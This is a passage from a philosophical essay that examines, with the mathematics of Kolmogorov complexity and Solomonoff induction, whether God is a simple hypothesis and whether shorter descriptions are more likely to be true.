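### Is a designer as complex as the design?

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins is better known for applying this kind of argument directly to God. In *Why There Almost Certainly Is No God* (2006), he argues that intelligent beings come late into the universe, as products of evolution or some similar process, and so can't have designed it. Some theists say God tuned the constants of physics to permit life. Dawkins replies that whoever tuned the constants would have to be at least as improbable as their values.

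*Richard Dawkins on the “simplicity” of God* (Why Evolution Is True, 2023) quotes the definition of complexity Dawkins had in mind, which is the smallest number of words, or strictly bits, needed to describe something. A book on the anatomy of the lobster would be longer than an equally detailed one on the centipede, because most of the centipede's segments are alike and the writer can describe one and say "repeat". A heap of junk has many different parts but is simple, since any rearrangement of them is still a heap of junk. This definition is close to Kolmogorov complexity, so we can use its mathematics to check Dawkins's claim about the designer.

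The claim is true of a designer who is bound to produce one particular result. Suppose the constants take 300 bits to write down and have no shorter description. A description of God from which we could work out the exact constants couldn't be much shorter than 300 bits, because it would then give us a shorter description of the constants. But the claim is false in general. A short program can print every possible record of a million coin flips, though almost every one of those records takes about a million bits to describe on its own. A God who created every possible world could likewise be simpler than a lobster. Similarly, the philosopher Gage, in *Is the God Hypothesis improbable?*, quotes Dawkins as saying that the multiverse, a vast collection of universes, is extravagant but simple, provided that each universe has simple laws.

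Most theists believe in something between these two cases, a God who wanted life but not necessarily these exact constants. Suppose that one setting in 2^200 permits life, and that God was certain to choose one of those at random. Our constants are then 2^200 times more probable than under blind chance, which gives the hypothesis a 200-bit advantage. If describing God takes only the 152 bits of the phrase, the hypothesis still beats chance by 48 bits, or roughly 280 trillion to one. If it takes a file anywhere near as long as an AI model's, the 200 bits make no noticeable difference.

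Wielenberg (2009), in *Dawkins's Gambit, Hume's Aroma, and God's Simplicity*, complains that Dawkins mostly repeats his claim about the designer instead of supporting it. He adds that the argument depends on complex things being unlikely to come into existence by chance. Theists such as Gregory Ganssle hold that God exists necessarily, so God could not have failed to exist and never came into existence. Wielenberg thinks this defeats Dawkins's argument, but it doesn't defeat a prior based on description length, because a necessary truth can still be improbable for someone who doesn't know it. The trillionth digit of pi could not have been different, but anyone who hasn't looked it up should give each of the ten digits an equal chance.

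*The “who designed the designer?” objection to design arguments* makes a different criticism, which is that Dawkins seems to infer from God's highly advanced mental faculties that God must be complex in the sense of having internal structure, and this doesn't follow. Alexander acknowledged much the same gap in his footnote. Counting bits doesn't close the gap, as the chess program shows, but it does require a theist to do more than say that God is immaterial and has no parts. The theist would have to give a description from which someone could in principle work out what God would think or do.

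Gage points out that the God hypothesis fits in a single sentence, but so does a hypothesis about Thor. He is more persuasive when he argues that an explanation need not be simpler than what it explains. Astronomers explained small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing Neptune, a planet with its own atmosphere and moons. But they needed to specify little more than a mass and an orbit, and they already knew about planets.

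A theist could give up the claim that God is simple and rely on his necessary existence instead. Wielenberg, drawing on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, asks why the universe shouldn't exist necessarily without a God if something complex can exist necessarily. The question doesn't arise for Thomas Aquinas's God, who has no complexity of any kind. But a character in Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* objects that a wholly simple and unchanging mind would have no thought, reason or will, and so would be "no mind at all".

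Defenders of Aquinas reply that we shouldn't expect to understand such a mind. The Dominican friar Thomas Crean compares us to a dog, which can't imagine how anyone could think of a million oak trees at once. Wielenberg accepts that a being we can't understand may exist, but he doubts that it would explain much. The same problem arises when we count bits. A perfectly simple God may be a very short hypothesis, but if we can't work out what such a God would be likely to create, the hypothesis doesn't make our evidence any more probable.

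## The case that a shorter description is no evidence of truth

Adelstein and Alexander disagree about how long a description of God has to be, but both treat length as a reason for doubt. Several philosophers and computer scientists question that assumption. If they are right, a theist who found a short description of God would still have to explain why short descriptions are more likely to be true.

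Everyday reasoning seems to favour simplicity. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, imagine someone whose watch shows one o'clock. It could be one o'clock, but it could also be three o'clock with the watch two hours slow, or ten in the morning if a friend set the watch forward as a joke. All three explanations fit what the person sees, yet nobody takes the last two seriously. Statisticians also favour simplicity when they fit curves to noisy measurements. A curve that passes as close as possible to every point is usually far from the true one and predicts new points badly, so they accept a slightly worse fit to get a simpler curve.

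### Long hypotheses have to be improbable on average

Another argument is mathematical and applies even to someone who dislikes simple theories. The probabilities of rival hypotheses can't add up to more than one, so at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1% or more, and at most a million can have a probability of one in a million or more. There are infinitely many possible programs but only finitely many of any given length, so any prior that covers them all must give very little probability to each program beyond some length.

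But this doesn't tell us which short hypotheses deserve weight. Someone could give half the probability to one program of a billion bits and almost none to anything shorter, provided the probabilities shrank toward zero for longer programs. We could also swap the probabilities of any two hypotheses, and the probabilities would still shrink toward zero along the list.

The argument helps Alexander more than Adelstein. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so if each describes a different hypothesis, their average probability can't exceed 2^(−L). Anyone who gives a substantial prior to one hypothesis of 8×10^13 bits, the size of Alexander's AI file, needs a reason for favoring it over an enormous number of others. A short hypothesis has fewer rivals of its own length, but that alone doesn't justify giving it a high probability.

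Rathmanner and Hutter derive the usual prior, in which every extra bit halves a program's weight, by treating all strings of bits of the same length as equally likely. Suppose the true program has at most ten bits. If a program needs only three bits, the other seven don't affect its output, so 128 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings begin with it and produce that output. Its share is one in eight, or 2^(−3). A nine-bit program gets only two of the strings.

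*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) makes this indifference an explicit principle, but its own example shows that the resulting probabilities depend on the choice of code. A box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the first bit of the code separates fruit from vegetables and a second bit separates the two fruits, indifference about each bit gives the carrot a probability of one half and each fruit a quarter. If the code instead has one symbol for each object, all three get a third.

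### The bound on prediction errors

The best argument for the halving rule is that it predicts well. Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that a predictor using this rule as its prior makes a limited total error, and that the limit depends on the complexity of whatever produces the data.

The simplest case is a source that produces a fixed sequence of bits, where the shortest program for the sequence is K bits long. Solomonoff's predictor gives that program a weight of 2^(−K) and never excludes it, because the program outputs every bit correctly. So the probability that the predictor gave in advance to the sequence so far can't fall below 2^(−K). This probability is also the product of the probabilities it gave to each bit. Whenever it gave the bit that came next a probability of one half or less, the product fell by at least half, so this can happen at most K times. If the source has a 300-bit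 program, the predictor makes no more than 300 such mistakes, however long the sequence goes on.

For a source with some randomness, let *q*_t be the true probability that bit *t* is a 1, and *p*_t the probability that the predictor gives it. Then

E[ Σ_t (*p*_t − *q*_t)² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2,

where E is the average over everything the source might produce, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the source's probabilities. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, the total squared error for a 300-bit source is at most about 208 on average. The sum has infinitely many terms, so the errors must eventually become negligible.

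This result is remarkable because the predictor starts out knowing only that some program could generate the source's probabilities. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes it as the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. But it is less useful for choosing between explanations that predict the same things. If a theist and an atheist expect identical observations, they will make the same errors, so we can't use a limit on errors to decide which of them is right.

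### Does the bound justify Occam's razor?

*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) argues that one justification for preferring simple hypotheses is circular. The justification is that Solomonoff's predictor prefers simple hypotheses and is provably reliable, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

The proof works equally well for priors that have nothing to do with length. If a prior gives the true source a weight of *w*, the predictor can make at most log₂(1/*w*) of the mistakes counted above. Someone who gave our 300-bit source a prior of one in a thousand, for no good reason, would make at most nine such mistakes, while the limit under the halving rule is 300. Errors stay low when the prior gives the truth a good share of the probability. The halving rule gives short programs a large share, so it does well if the truth is short, but the theorem doesn't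 show that the truth is short.

Sterkenburg makes this point with a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter. The theorem shows that the predictors that prefer data a universal computer can compress are the same as the predictors that spread their prior over every source whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, and over no others. So the supposed proof of Occam's razor shows only that predictors which assume a computable source are reliable if the source is computable.

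Rathmanner and Hutter think the assumption is harmless, because every physical system we know of seems to be computable. That may be true, but it is a belief about the world, and the prior is supposed to come before such beliefs. They also point out that the prior gives zero probability to sources that no program can imitate. It therefore rules out an uncomputable world, or a mind whose answers no program could reproduce, before anyone looks at the evidence.

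In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) questions whether simplicity contributes anything to the method. The predictor is reliable because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class. We can describe the same predictor without mentioning program lengths, and it is just as reliable under that description.

He also discusses a finding that looks more favourable to simplicity. Mingard and colleagues set the parameters of small neural networks at random and recorded which logical functions the networks computed. Functions that a standard compression algorithm could shorten came up far more often than others, roughly in line with the halving rule. If real-world data also tend to be compressible, that would help explain why such networks learn so well. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important, but thinks it concerns one particular bias and the data that suit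 it. I think the same is true of the evidence for simplicity in general. It comes from problems inside our world, and nobody has a sample of creators on which to test the preference for simplicity.

### Predictors that nobody can run

In 2016 Sterkenburg suggested a better way to defend the method. Even if the world isn't computable, our own methods of prediction presumably are, since we have to carry them out. If Solomonoff's predictor eventually did as well as any method we could use, it would be the best we could hope for. In his dissertation, *Universal prediction* (2018), he concluded that this defence fails too.

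In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any such predictor, a computer can produce a sequence by working out, at each step, which bit the predictor gives a higher probability and writing down the other one, or 0 if the two are equally likely. The predictor never gives the correct next bit of this sequence more than a 50% chance. The argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's predictor, but only because no computer can run it, so we can't use that predictor ourselves.

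People who use the theory usually reply that we can approximate it, for instance by limiting how long each program may run. They answer the separate complaint that the prior depends on the choice of programming language by saying that predictors based on different languages almost certainly come to agree as the data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows that the two replies conflict.

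The guarantee of agreement holds only if the predictors give zero probability to the same things. The ideal predictors do, but computable approximations may not, because each one gives zero probability to the sequence that Putnam's construction produces for it. For a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin flip, that sequence is an endless run of zeros, to which another computable predictor might give probability one. When two predictors differ in this way, at least one of them must give some probability to shared evidence driving them towards complete disagreement.

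We could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but that would reject some computable patterns in advance, which the method was meant to avoid. Neth's result means that we can't use ideal predictors to dismiss the choice of language as unimportant and then switch to approximations to solve the problem of computability. It doesn't show that sensible approximations will disagree in practice.

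Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, goes further and denies that any notion of simplicity is privileged. He shows that for any finite set of hypotheses that fit the data so far, some universal language makes any chosen one the shortest. More data don't remove this freedom, because we can always choose another language afterwards. But if we fix the language before seeing the data, enough data will overcome its initial bias, as long as the hypotheses make different predictions. Muhlstein accepts this, and concludes that learning always starts from a guess and that we can measure only how much we improve on it. In his view, good guesses come from earlier learning, including science, culture and biological evolution. This plausibly explains why scientists' sense of simplicity is useful, but it gives us less reason to trust that sense about what existed before there was anything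 to learn from.

### Weak constraints and short forms

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, thinks length is the wrong measure for choosing between hypotheses. In Bennett (2023), *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, he recommends choosing the weakest hypothesis, the one that rules out least, among those that give the right answers in the known cases. "All things are blue crabs" is short but very strong, since it rules out almost everything. In his formal language, a statement is a set of basic facts, its length is the number of facts in it, and its weakness is the number of statements that contain all those facts.

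Bennett proves that if every possible task is equally likely, choosing the weakest hypothesis gives the best chance of being right in new cases. He also gives a small example in which the shorter of two hypotheses is not the weaker one. The shorter hypothesis contains one fact and is compatible with two complete statements, while the other contains two facts and is compatible with four.

Bennett then compared the rules on binary arithmetic. For addition, and separately for multiplication, he joined each of the 16 four-bit inputs to its four-bit answer, making 16 strings of eight bits. A program had to fill in one chosen bit of each string from the other seven. In each trial he gave the program between 4 and 14 of the complete strings, and it found both the weakest and the shortest hypothesis that fitted them. A hypothesis counted as successful only if it reproduced all 16 strings exactly.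 He ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

| Operation | Examples seen | Success, weakest | Success, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

Bennett's later paper, *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), reports this as an improvement of 110–500%. According to the original paper, the weakest hypothesis succeeded at 110–500% *of* the rate of the shortest, which is an improvement of 10–400%. Both extremes come from the trials with six examples, where successes were rare and the figures are least certain. The difference is still large with ten or more examples, where the weakest hypothesis succeeded two to three times as often.

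The experiment shows that the shortest hypothesis isn't always the best one, but it doesn't show that weakness is better in general. Bennett wrote the hypotheses in a simple logical language, and the shortest ones might have done much better in a language with a symbol for addition. His proof also depends on every task being equally likely, which is as much an assumption about the world as Solomonoff's assumption that a program produces the data.

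In the 2024 paper, Bennett tries to explain why short hypotheses still succeed so often. Bennett argues that if a language had a basic term for every possible fact, every hypothesis could be one term long, and length would be no guide to the truth. Real languages and brains have limited vocabularies, and processes such as natural selection favour vocabularies that express weak, widely useful constraints briefly, so short hypotheses tend to be right because they tend to be weak.

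Preferring weaker hypotheses doesn't obviously help the theist. "Some mind made the universe" is weaker than "a mind without limits made the universe", and must be at least as probable, because it is true whenever the second claim is. A theist also can't weaken the hypothesis by allowing God to want anything at all. Bennett's hypotheses have to give the right answers in the known cases, and the hypothesis that God might want anything gives no particular answer.

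### Whole theories and the things inside them

The halving rule, even if we accept it, applies to complete theories and not to each object whose existence a theory implies. A program for the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe might be short and still produce galaxies, lobsters and human brains. We count the program's bits but don't add the bits needed to describe each brain, just as we don't add a million zeros to the length of the short program that prints them.

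If the laws involve chance, the program has to specify only the probabilities of different outcomes, not which animals will evolve or how their neurons will connect. Describing one particular brain could take an enormous number of extra bits, but the theory doesn't need them unless it implies that this exact brain had to exist.

So the length of a mind's description counts against a theory only if the theory has to include that description. Alexander's objection applies to a God who exists before any laws and whose abilities don't follow from anything simpler, but not to an equally able being that evolved, or that other beings built, in a universe with short laws. This is one reason Alexander treats the idea that we live in a simulation differently from theism. The people running the simulation could have very complicated minds, but they would be made of matter and have a history like ours.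 We would still have to ask how likely the laws of their universe were to produce them, and how likely they would then be to simulate us.

Adelstein can accept all of this, since he also counts only what is fundamental. He would say that God's thoughts and creations follow from a short starting point, much as brains follow from physics. The comparison works only if the starting point has specific consequences. We can write down the equations of physics and calculate what they imply, but for God we have the phrase "mind without limits" and people's judgements about what such a mind would do.

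### One chance in ten thousand

Adelstein's fallback argument is meant to work even for people who doubt all this. It multiplies two chances of 1% to give God a prior of at least 1 in 10,000. He compares it to a choice between two theories of physics, one that is definitely very complicated and one that may be incoherent but is extremely simple if it works. He thinks we should prefer the second, because even a small chance that it works can outweigh the penalty for the first one's complexity.

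The multiplication is valid. If we are unsure how to measure simplicity, we can average the priors that the different measures give, weighting each by our confidence in the measure. Suppose we are 99% confident in Alexander's measure, which makes God's prior practically zero, and 1% confident in Adelstein's, which makes it 1%. The average is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Almost all of it comes from Adelstein's measure, which we think is probably wrong, so making God's program a trillion times longer would barely change the result.

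Alexander's gremlins, his supposedly simple explanation of quantum gravity, depend on the same feature. Suppose the true theory takes 100 bits to describe beyond what physicists already know, so that its prior is 2^(−100), or about 1 in 10^30. If Adelstein's method gives the gremlins a prior of 1 in 10,000, they start out about 10^26 times more probable than the true theory. Alexander concludes that Adelstein must be applying the complexity penalty in the wrong place, or giving too small a penalty to the claim that something is perfectly simple.

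Adelstein could answer that nobody has any reason to think gremlins are simple, whereas some philosophers have argued on independent grounds that minds are fundamental. That difference is real and could justify giving the gremlins much less than 1%. But then the argument depends on how good those philosophers' arguments are, and no longer just on modesty about what we might have got wrong.

The gremlin hypothesis also predicts the evidence poorly. Suppose the true theory correctly predicts 200 yes-or-no measurements, while the gremlin hypothesis gives each result a 50% chance because gremlins might do anything. The evidence then favours the true theory by a factor of 2^200, which far outweighs the gremlins' prior advantage of about 2^87. A prior that is much too generous does little harm when a rival theory makes detailed predictions that come true. It matters much more in the debate about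 God, where people disagree about what God would be likely to create.

The weakest step in the argument may be the assumption that if God is simple in one of the senses Adelstein gives, God deserves a prior of at least 1%. At most 100 rival hypotheses can have a prior that high, so even someone who grants that God is simple needs a further reason to put God among them.

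## Whether "mind" can be a basic term of the language

When Alexander counts the bits in a mind, he assumes a language like Python, in which a program has to spell out how the mind works. A theist can reject this assumption, because description length is defined only relative to a language. If the language already has a term for mind, the program could be two lines long. Alexander describes this counterargument himself and writes the program as `import Mind; limits = 0`.

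The theist claims that mind is a primitive, an item we can name in the language without describing its parts. Python's `import` works similarly. It fetches a library, which is code that someone has already written and stored. The program stays short however long the library is, because nobody counts the library as part of it. Aircraft are not primitives, so a designer has to describe every component of a starship. If the claim is right, removing limits could make a mind simpler even though it doesn't make an aircraft simpler.

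A short line can stand for any amount of material. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) lists several ways to specify *Hamlet*. The full text works for any reader. A compressed file is shorter but needs software to unpack it, and a command that downloads the play is shorter still but needs an internet connection. For someone who knows the play by heart, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. The line `import Mind` resembles this last case, and the dispute is about whether anything justifies treating an unlimited mind as already known.

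### A language in which God costs one bit

In *Interlude ס*, a chapter of Alexander's novel *Unsong*, a character called Ana gives an extreme version of the idea. She measures complexity by the length of a program, so that the weather is as complex as the most efficient weather simulator. God, she says, is one bit, the digit 1, and nothingness is the digit 0. One friend asks whether zero bits wouldn't be simpler than either. The narrator proposes negative infinity, an infinitely bad being, and Ana objects that the minus sign takes an extra pen stroke. Another friend rightly protests that this is only a convention, since in a language whose basic term was for the bad being, the good one would need the minus sign.

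We can easily build a real programming language in which Ana's count is correct. Suppose a file of 8×10^13 bits, the size Alexander gives for GPT-5, would behave as God does when a computer ran it. The new language is Python with one rule changed. The single bit 1 is a complete program that runs the God file, and any program that starts with 0 runs the Python program after the 0. This language can do everything Python can, and every ordinary program is only one bit longer. But the program for God is now one bit long, so under the halving rule God's prior is one half, and everything else shares the other half.

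The invariance theorem allows this. It limits how far description lengths in two languages can differ, but the limit is the length of an interpreter. A Python interpreter for the new language has to contain the God file, so it is about 8×10^13 bits long. God's description takes one bit in the new language and about 8×10^13 bits in Python, so the difference is within the limit. The prior is therefore one half in the new language and one in a number with 24 trillion digits in Python.

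The same trick works for hypotheses that don't involve God. Putting gremlins in the file instead would give them a prior of one half. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes the general trick and adds that for any two strings, someone can construct a universal machine that reverses which of them is simpler. A machine could even make a row of zeros more complex than any other string of the same length.

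Mathematicians treat the choice of language as a detail because they are usually interested in what happens as a string gets longer. Sterkenburg explains that if we fix two languages and follow a growing sequence, the complexities per bit in the two languages converge. But if we fix one sequence and then choose the languages, the difference can be arbitrarily large. The dispute about God is of the second kind, since there is one hypothesis and people are still choosing the language.

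Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" languages to agree to within hundreds of bits. By that standard, Python and the God language can't both be reasonable, but that doesn't settle which one to reject. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's doubt that anyone could choose a particular language without being arbitrary. *Realism about the external world* (2026) is stricter and accepts only predictions that come out the same on every universal machine. That policy is sensible in physics, where there are plenty of data. Applied to the prior for God, it would exclude both Adelstein's claim that the hypothesis is simple and Alexander's penalty, because neither result holds in every language.

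### The words of an ideal language

Adelstein answers the charge of rigging by saying that his ideal language has words only for fundamental things, so nobody can add a term for convenience. It has a term for mind because Adelstein is a dualist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* defines dualism in this sense as the theory that the mental and the physical are radically different kinds of thing. Adelstein holds that neither reduces to the other.

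If dualism is true, an ideal language would need at least one mental term. However, a term for a fundamental kind of thing carries very little information by itself. Electric charge is presumably fundamental, and the ideal language would have a short word for it, but we would still need Maxwell's equations to describe how charges behave, and their length counts too. "Charge without limit" would not describe a very powerful computer, although computers run on charge. Similarly, someone who adds "mind" to the language still has to describe what minds do, and the two-line program leaves that description out, as if it came with the word.

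In a blog post of 4 February, *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, Alexander Pruss (2026) raises a different difficulty. He imagines setting priors by typing symbols of some language at random until an end mark appears, and keeping only the strings that describe exactly one situation. The prior of a situation is the chance that such a string describes it. If the situations are ways of colouring ravens, random typing will produce "all ravens are black" far more often than a description of some irregular mix of colours. Pruss likes this result but thinks the choice of language is a big problem. Ideally we would use the language whose terms match the real divisions in nature, but we don't know which language that is.

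Pruss rejects the reply that the ideal language fixes the priors we *ought* to have, even if we can't work them out, because finding out which concepts match nature is one of the main purposes of inquiry. He borrows Thomas Kuhn's distinction between ordinary science, which works within an existing vocabulary, and revolutionary science, which invents a new one. Revolutionary scientists argue that the world can be described more simply in their new language, which is therefore probably closer to nature. If the correct priors already reflected which concepts match nature, rational people would have to finish much of this work before they began inquiring.

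This seems a serious problem for Adelstein, who wants to know that mind belongs to the ideal language before he looks at the evidence for God. He can answer that the case for dualism rests on philosophical arguments rather than experiments, but then the prior probability of God's existence is no more secure than those arguments, which are disputed.

Pruss agrees that the language must be restricted in some way. Otherwise people could choose one in which only fairies have short descriptions, and no amount of ordinary inquiry would bring them much closer to the truth. He proposes a language suited to human communication and gives two reasons to expect it to lead to the truth. Human nature may require us to place some trust in human nature, and a good God who loves truth would have made that trust well founded.

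Under this proposal "mind" is a short word, so theists may welcome it. But they can't use the second reason, because an argument for God can't begin with a prior that is trustworthy only if God exists. Even if we accept the proposal, it isn't enough for their argument, because Pruss counts only strings that describe one situation exactly. "All ravens are black" fixes the colour of every raven, but "There is a mind without limits" leaves open whether that mind made our universe, a different one or nothing. A theist would have to add the rest of the description before there was anything to count.

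### Consciousness is mysterious, computation is not

Alexander expected Adelstein to say that "aircraft" is a label for things people assemble, while mind is a real ingredient of the world. Alexander replies that "mind" covers two things, consciousness and computation. In his account, consciousness is hard to explain, so people may suppose that it depends on something non-physical, which they naturally call Mind. Since everyone knows that thinking goes on in the mind, they then suppose that this non-physical thing does the thinking. Alexander is willing to leave open whether consciousness is physical, but he thinks the evidence that ordinary matter does the computing is overwhelming, and he lists six kinds of it.

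Strokes and head injuries impair thinking in different ways depending on which part of the brain they damage. Damage to Broca's area, for example, affects language. So particular abilities depend on particular brain tissue, which would be odd if a non-physical mind supplied them all together.

Drugs provide similar evidence. LSD changes how people think, and antipsychotic drugs can make a psychotic person think better. The improvement is stronger evidence, because many kinds of interference could disrupt thinking but few would be expected to repair it.

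Genes associated with high intelligence or impulsiveness make people think differently. Genes affect the brain in ways biologists understand, but have no obvious way of altering anything non-physical. This suggests that at least some differences in how people think are physical.

When the brain shuts down and starts again, as in sleep, anaesthesia and coma, people report no thinking in between, or only the reduced kind found in dreams. This is the weakest item on the list because people can report only what they remember, so someone who had thought hard under anaesthesia and forgotten it would say the same. Still, if the soul could think without the brain, it is surprising that nobody wakes up with a problem solved.

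All four items are compatible with the theory that the brain is a receiver for thoughts that the soul produces. A damaged radio also distorts the music, and adjusting it improves the sound. Alexander's fifth item is harder for that theory to explain. Neuroscientists understand a few simple circuits in detail, including some that detect visual edges, and these circuits carry out the computation themselves. A defender of the receiver theory could say that the brain does some preliminary processing, sends the difficult part to the soul and then tidies up the answer. But every circuit that scientists explain leaves less for the soul to do. Alexander compares the receiver theory to a theory that the liver only teleports toxins to an ethereal liver, which does the real work. The evidence so far comes from simple parts of vision, so it shows a trend but doesn't prove that every kind of thinking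 can be explained this way.

The last item is artificial intelligence. AI systems are neural networks shaped by experience, they do many things people do by thinking, and their builders know they added no soul. Alexander calls this fatal to the receiver theory. Strictly, it shows only that matter can do this sort of computing, and a brain might still do it some other way. But it removes the main reason for bringing in a soul, which was that matter seemed unable to reason.

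In his second post, Alexander argues that if a programming command like `import Mind` worked, we would expect brains to use it, but they build minds laboriously, neuron by neuron. He imagines someone claiming that a universe-creating factory with skilled German union labour made the world, and that factories and Germans are infinitely simple. Nobody would accept this, because every factory we know of is complicated and has a long history, and he thinks the same is true of every mind we know of.

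A theist could object that a brain may be only partly assembled, with neurons doing the computing and consciousness imported from a primitive. That view is coherent, but it implies that the imported part does no computing.

### Would an unlimited consciousness know everything?

A dualist can accept all six items. Many dualists today are property dualists, who think the brain is a physical object with some mental properties that physics leaves out. They have no reason to deny that it computes with neurons. Even dualists who believe in a separate soul need not be greatly troubled. In *Giving Dualism its Due*, Lycan, a materialist, finds the standard objections to a separate soul unconvincing and thinks they shouldn't much impress a committed dualist. So Alexander's evidence probably doesn't refute dualism, but he only needs to show that whatever dualism adds to the world doesn't do the computing.

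That matters because Adelstein wants "mind without limits" to include knowing everything and being able to design a universe. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Adelstein asks why an unlimited mind should be all-knowing and not simply have infinitely intense experiences. He admits that the step from unlimited to all-knowing is the shakiest in his case, but answers that a mind ignorant of some fact is limited in an essential way, because something lies outside its awareness. A mind that wanted something done and couldn't do it would be limited too.

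Alexander replies that this sounds right only because of the word "mind". If we start with "consciousness" instead, the conclusion no longer seems obvious. An unlimited consciousness might be able to think, just as it might be able to paint the Taj Mahal pink, but he sees no reason it would want to do either.

This reply is a little too quick, because Adelstein is talking about what the being is aware of, not what it chooses to do. He could say that God doesn't compute anything. People need an algorithm for adding because they don't know the answer in advance. A being directly aware of every truth would know that 357 and 486 make 843 the way a person with a toothache knows that it hurts. Alexander's point that no algorithm for addition is zero bytes long would then not apply to God.

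But the theist now needs a new basic term for direct awareness of facts, including facts that no one has worked out. The usual arguments for dualism concern what experiences are like, such as the feel of pain or the look of red, so at most they support a basic term for experience, not for direct awareness of facts. In the conscious creatures we know, awareness of an answer comes after their own brain or someone else's has worked it out.

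Experience and knowledge also vary separately. Agonising pain is intense but involves knowing almost nothing. A pocket calculator gets sums right and presumably feels nothing. If intensity of experience is what goes to infinity, the result might be an infinitely strong sensation with no knowledge of arithmetic. To get omniscience, Adelstein has to choose a scale that already measures how much a mind knows. He may be right that such a scale is basic, but that is a further claim, and the evidence about brains counts against it.

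### Languages that evidence cannot correct

A bad choice of language usually does little long-run harm to prediction, because enough data will overcome the bias as long as the hypotheses predict different things. But it can do lasting harm to an agent that has to act on its beliefs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which weighs all computable environments by a prior like Solomonoff's and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

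Leike and Hutter chose an arbitrary routine, which could be as foolish as doing nothing. They then described a rigged world that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to the routine. If the agent ever departs from it, the agent never receives any reward again, which they call going to hell. They chose a prior that gives this world, say, a hundred times as much weight as the whole ordinary mixture of environments. The prior is still universal, since every computable environment keeps some weight.

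Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. The agent is about 99% confident that it lives in the rigged world, so it can't expect more than about 0.0099 from trying anything new. As long as it expects more than 0.01 from its routine, it keeps following that routine. Experience doesn't change its confidence, because the rigged world and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations for an agent that follows the routine. The agent could only find out that hell isn't there by deviating, so it never finds out.

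Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI. For some choices of language, this supposedly ideal agent scores almost as low as possible on a standard measure of intelligence. If we instead choose the measure's language to favor doing nothing, that policy scores almost as high as possible. Making the agent explore more than its beliefs recommend reduces the problem, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes, but Leike and Hutter warn that this exploration may be extremely harmful or dangerous.

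The God language has the same weakness wherever theism and its rivals predict the same observations, because the probability it gives God then stays at the prior of one half.

When the weights are a hundred to one, an ordinary program needs only about 7 extra bits to run in the rigged language. Running the rigged language's programs in the ordinary one takes an interpreter that includes the routine. That interpreter is long if the routine is complicated, but "do nothing" is very short, so a disastrous language can be close to a sensible one in both directions. Python programs need one extra bit to run in the God language, but running the God language's programs in Python takes an interpreter as long as the God file. A rule that required short interpreters in both directions would therefore exclude the God language if Alexander is right about the size of God's program, but it would allow the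 "do nothing" language.

### What would favour one language over another

The rule about interpreters has a more basic flaw. As Leike and Hutter point out, someone has to choose the language from which to measure the distances, so the original problem comes back. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to avoid this by imagining a process in which universal computers emulate one another at random. The long-run share of time the process spent on each computer would be that computer's natural weight. Unnatural computers should be hard to emulate, so they would get little weight. But he proved that no stable set of shares exists for the class of all computers. He thinks the reason for this failure suggests that every other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail too, although restricting the class of computers can reduce that dependence.

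Experience can't provide the starting point either. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and has to guess where 0 goes. The obvious rule leaves every number as it is and gives 0. But another rule, which takes the remainder when *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) is divided by 19, fits the same three cases and gives 9. The second rule looks contrived, but the first might look worse in a language that had a single symbol for the second. The learner could argue that simple rules have worked in the past, but that raises the same question of why they should keep working.

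Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give up on absolute simplicity and measure a description's length relative to an "information vantage point", meaning everything the reasoner already has access to. This resembles Pruss's choice of a human language, but without the appeal to God. The results for theism are mixed. "A mind like mine" may be a short description for each of us, because we each have a working mind to refer to. But nobody has an unlimited mind to refer to, and adding the words "without limits" doesn't specify one, just as "Text of Hamlet" doesn't tell a reader who has never come across the play what it says.

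Data can help us choose between languages once we have a starting point. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives every universal machine some initial weight and raises the weight of those that made the observed data more probable. Roughly, a language gains weight relative to others when it gives the data a shorter description. Young proves that this yields the same class of predictors as ordinary Solomonoff induction, so the initial weights are as much of a choice as a single language was. But they matter less as data accumulate, so we can test a proposed basic term by whether it shortens the description of what we observe.

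"Charge" easily qualifies as a basic term, since physicists use it to describe every electron and every flash of lightning. A term for a reasoning mind could also qualify if people went on reasoning perfectly whatever happened to their brains. Physics would then leave billions of reasoners unexplained, and a language with `import Mind` would describe them far more briefly than Python. But evidence about brain damage, drugs and neural circuits suggests that neurons do the reasoning, so the term would not shorten the description. A term for consciousness has better prospects, because if dualists are right, we would need it to describe every creature that feels anything.

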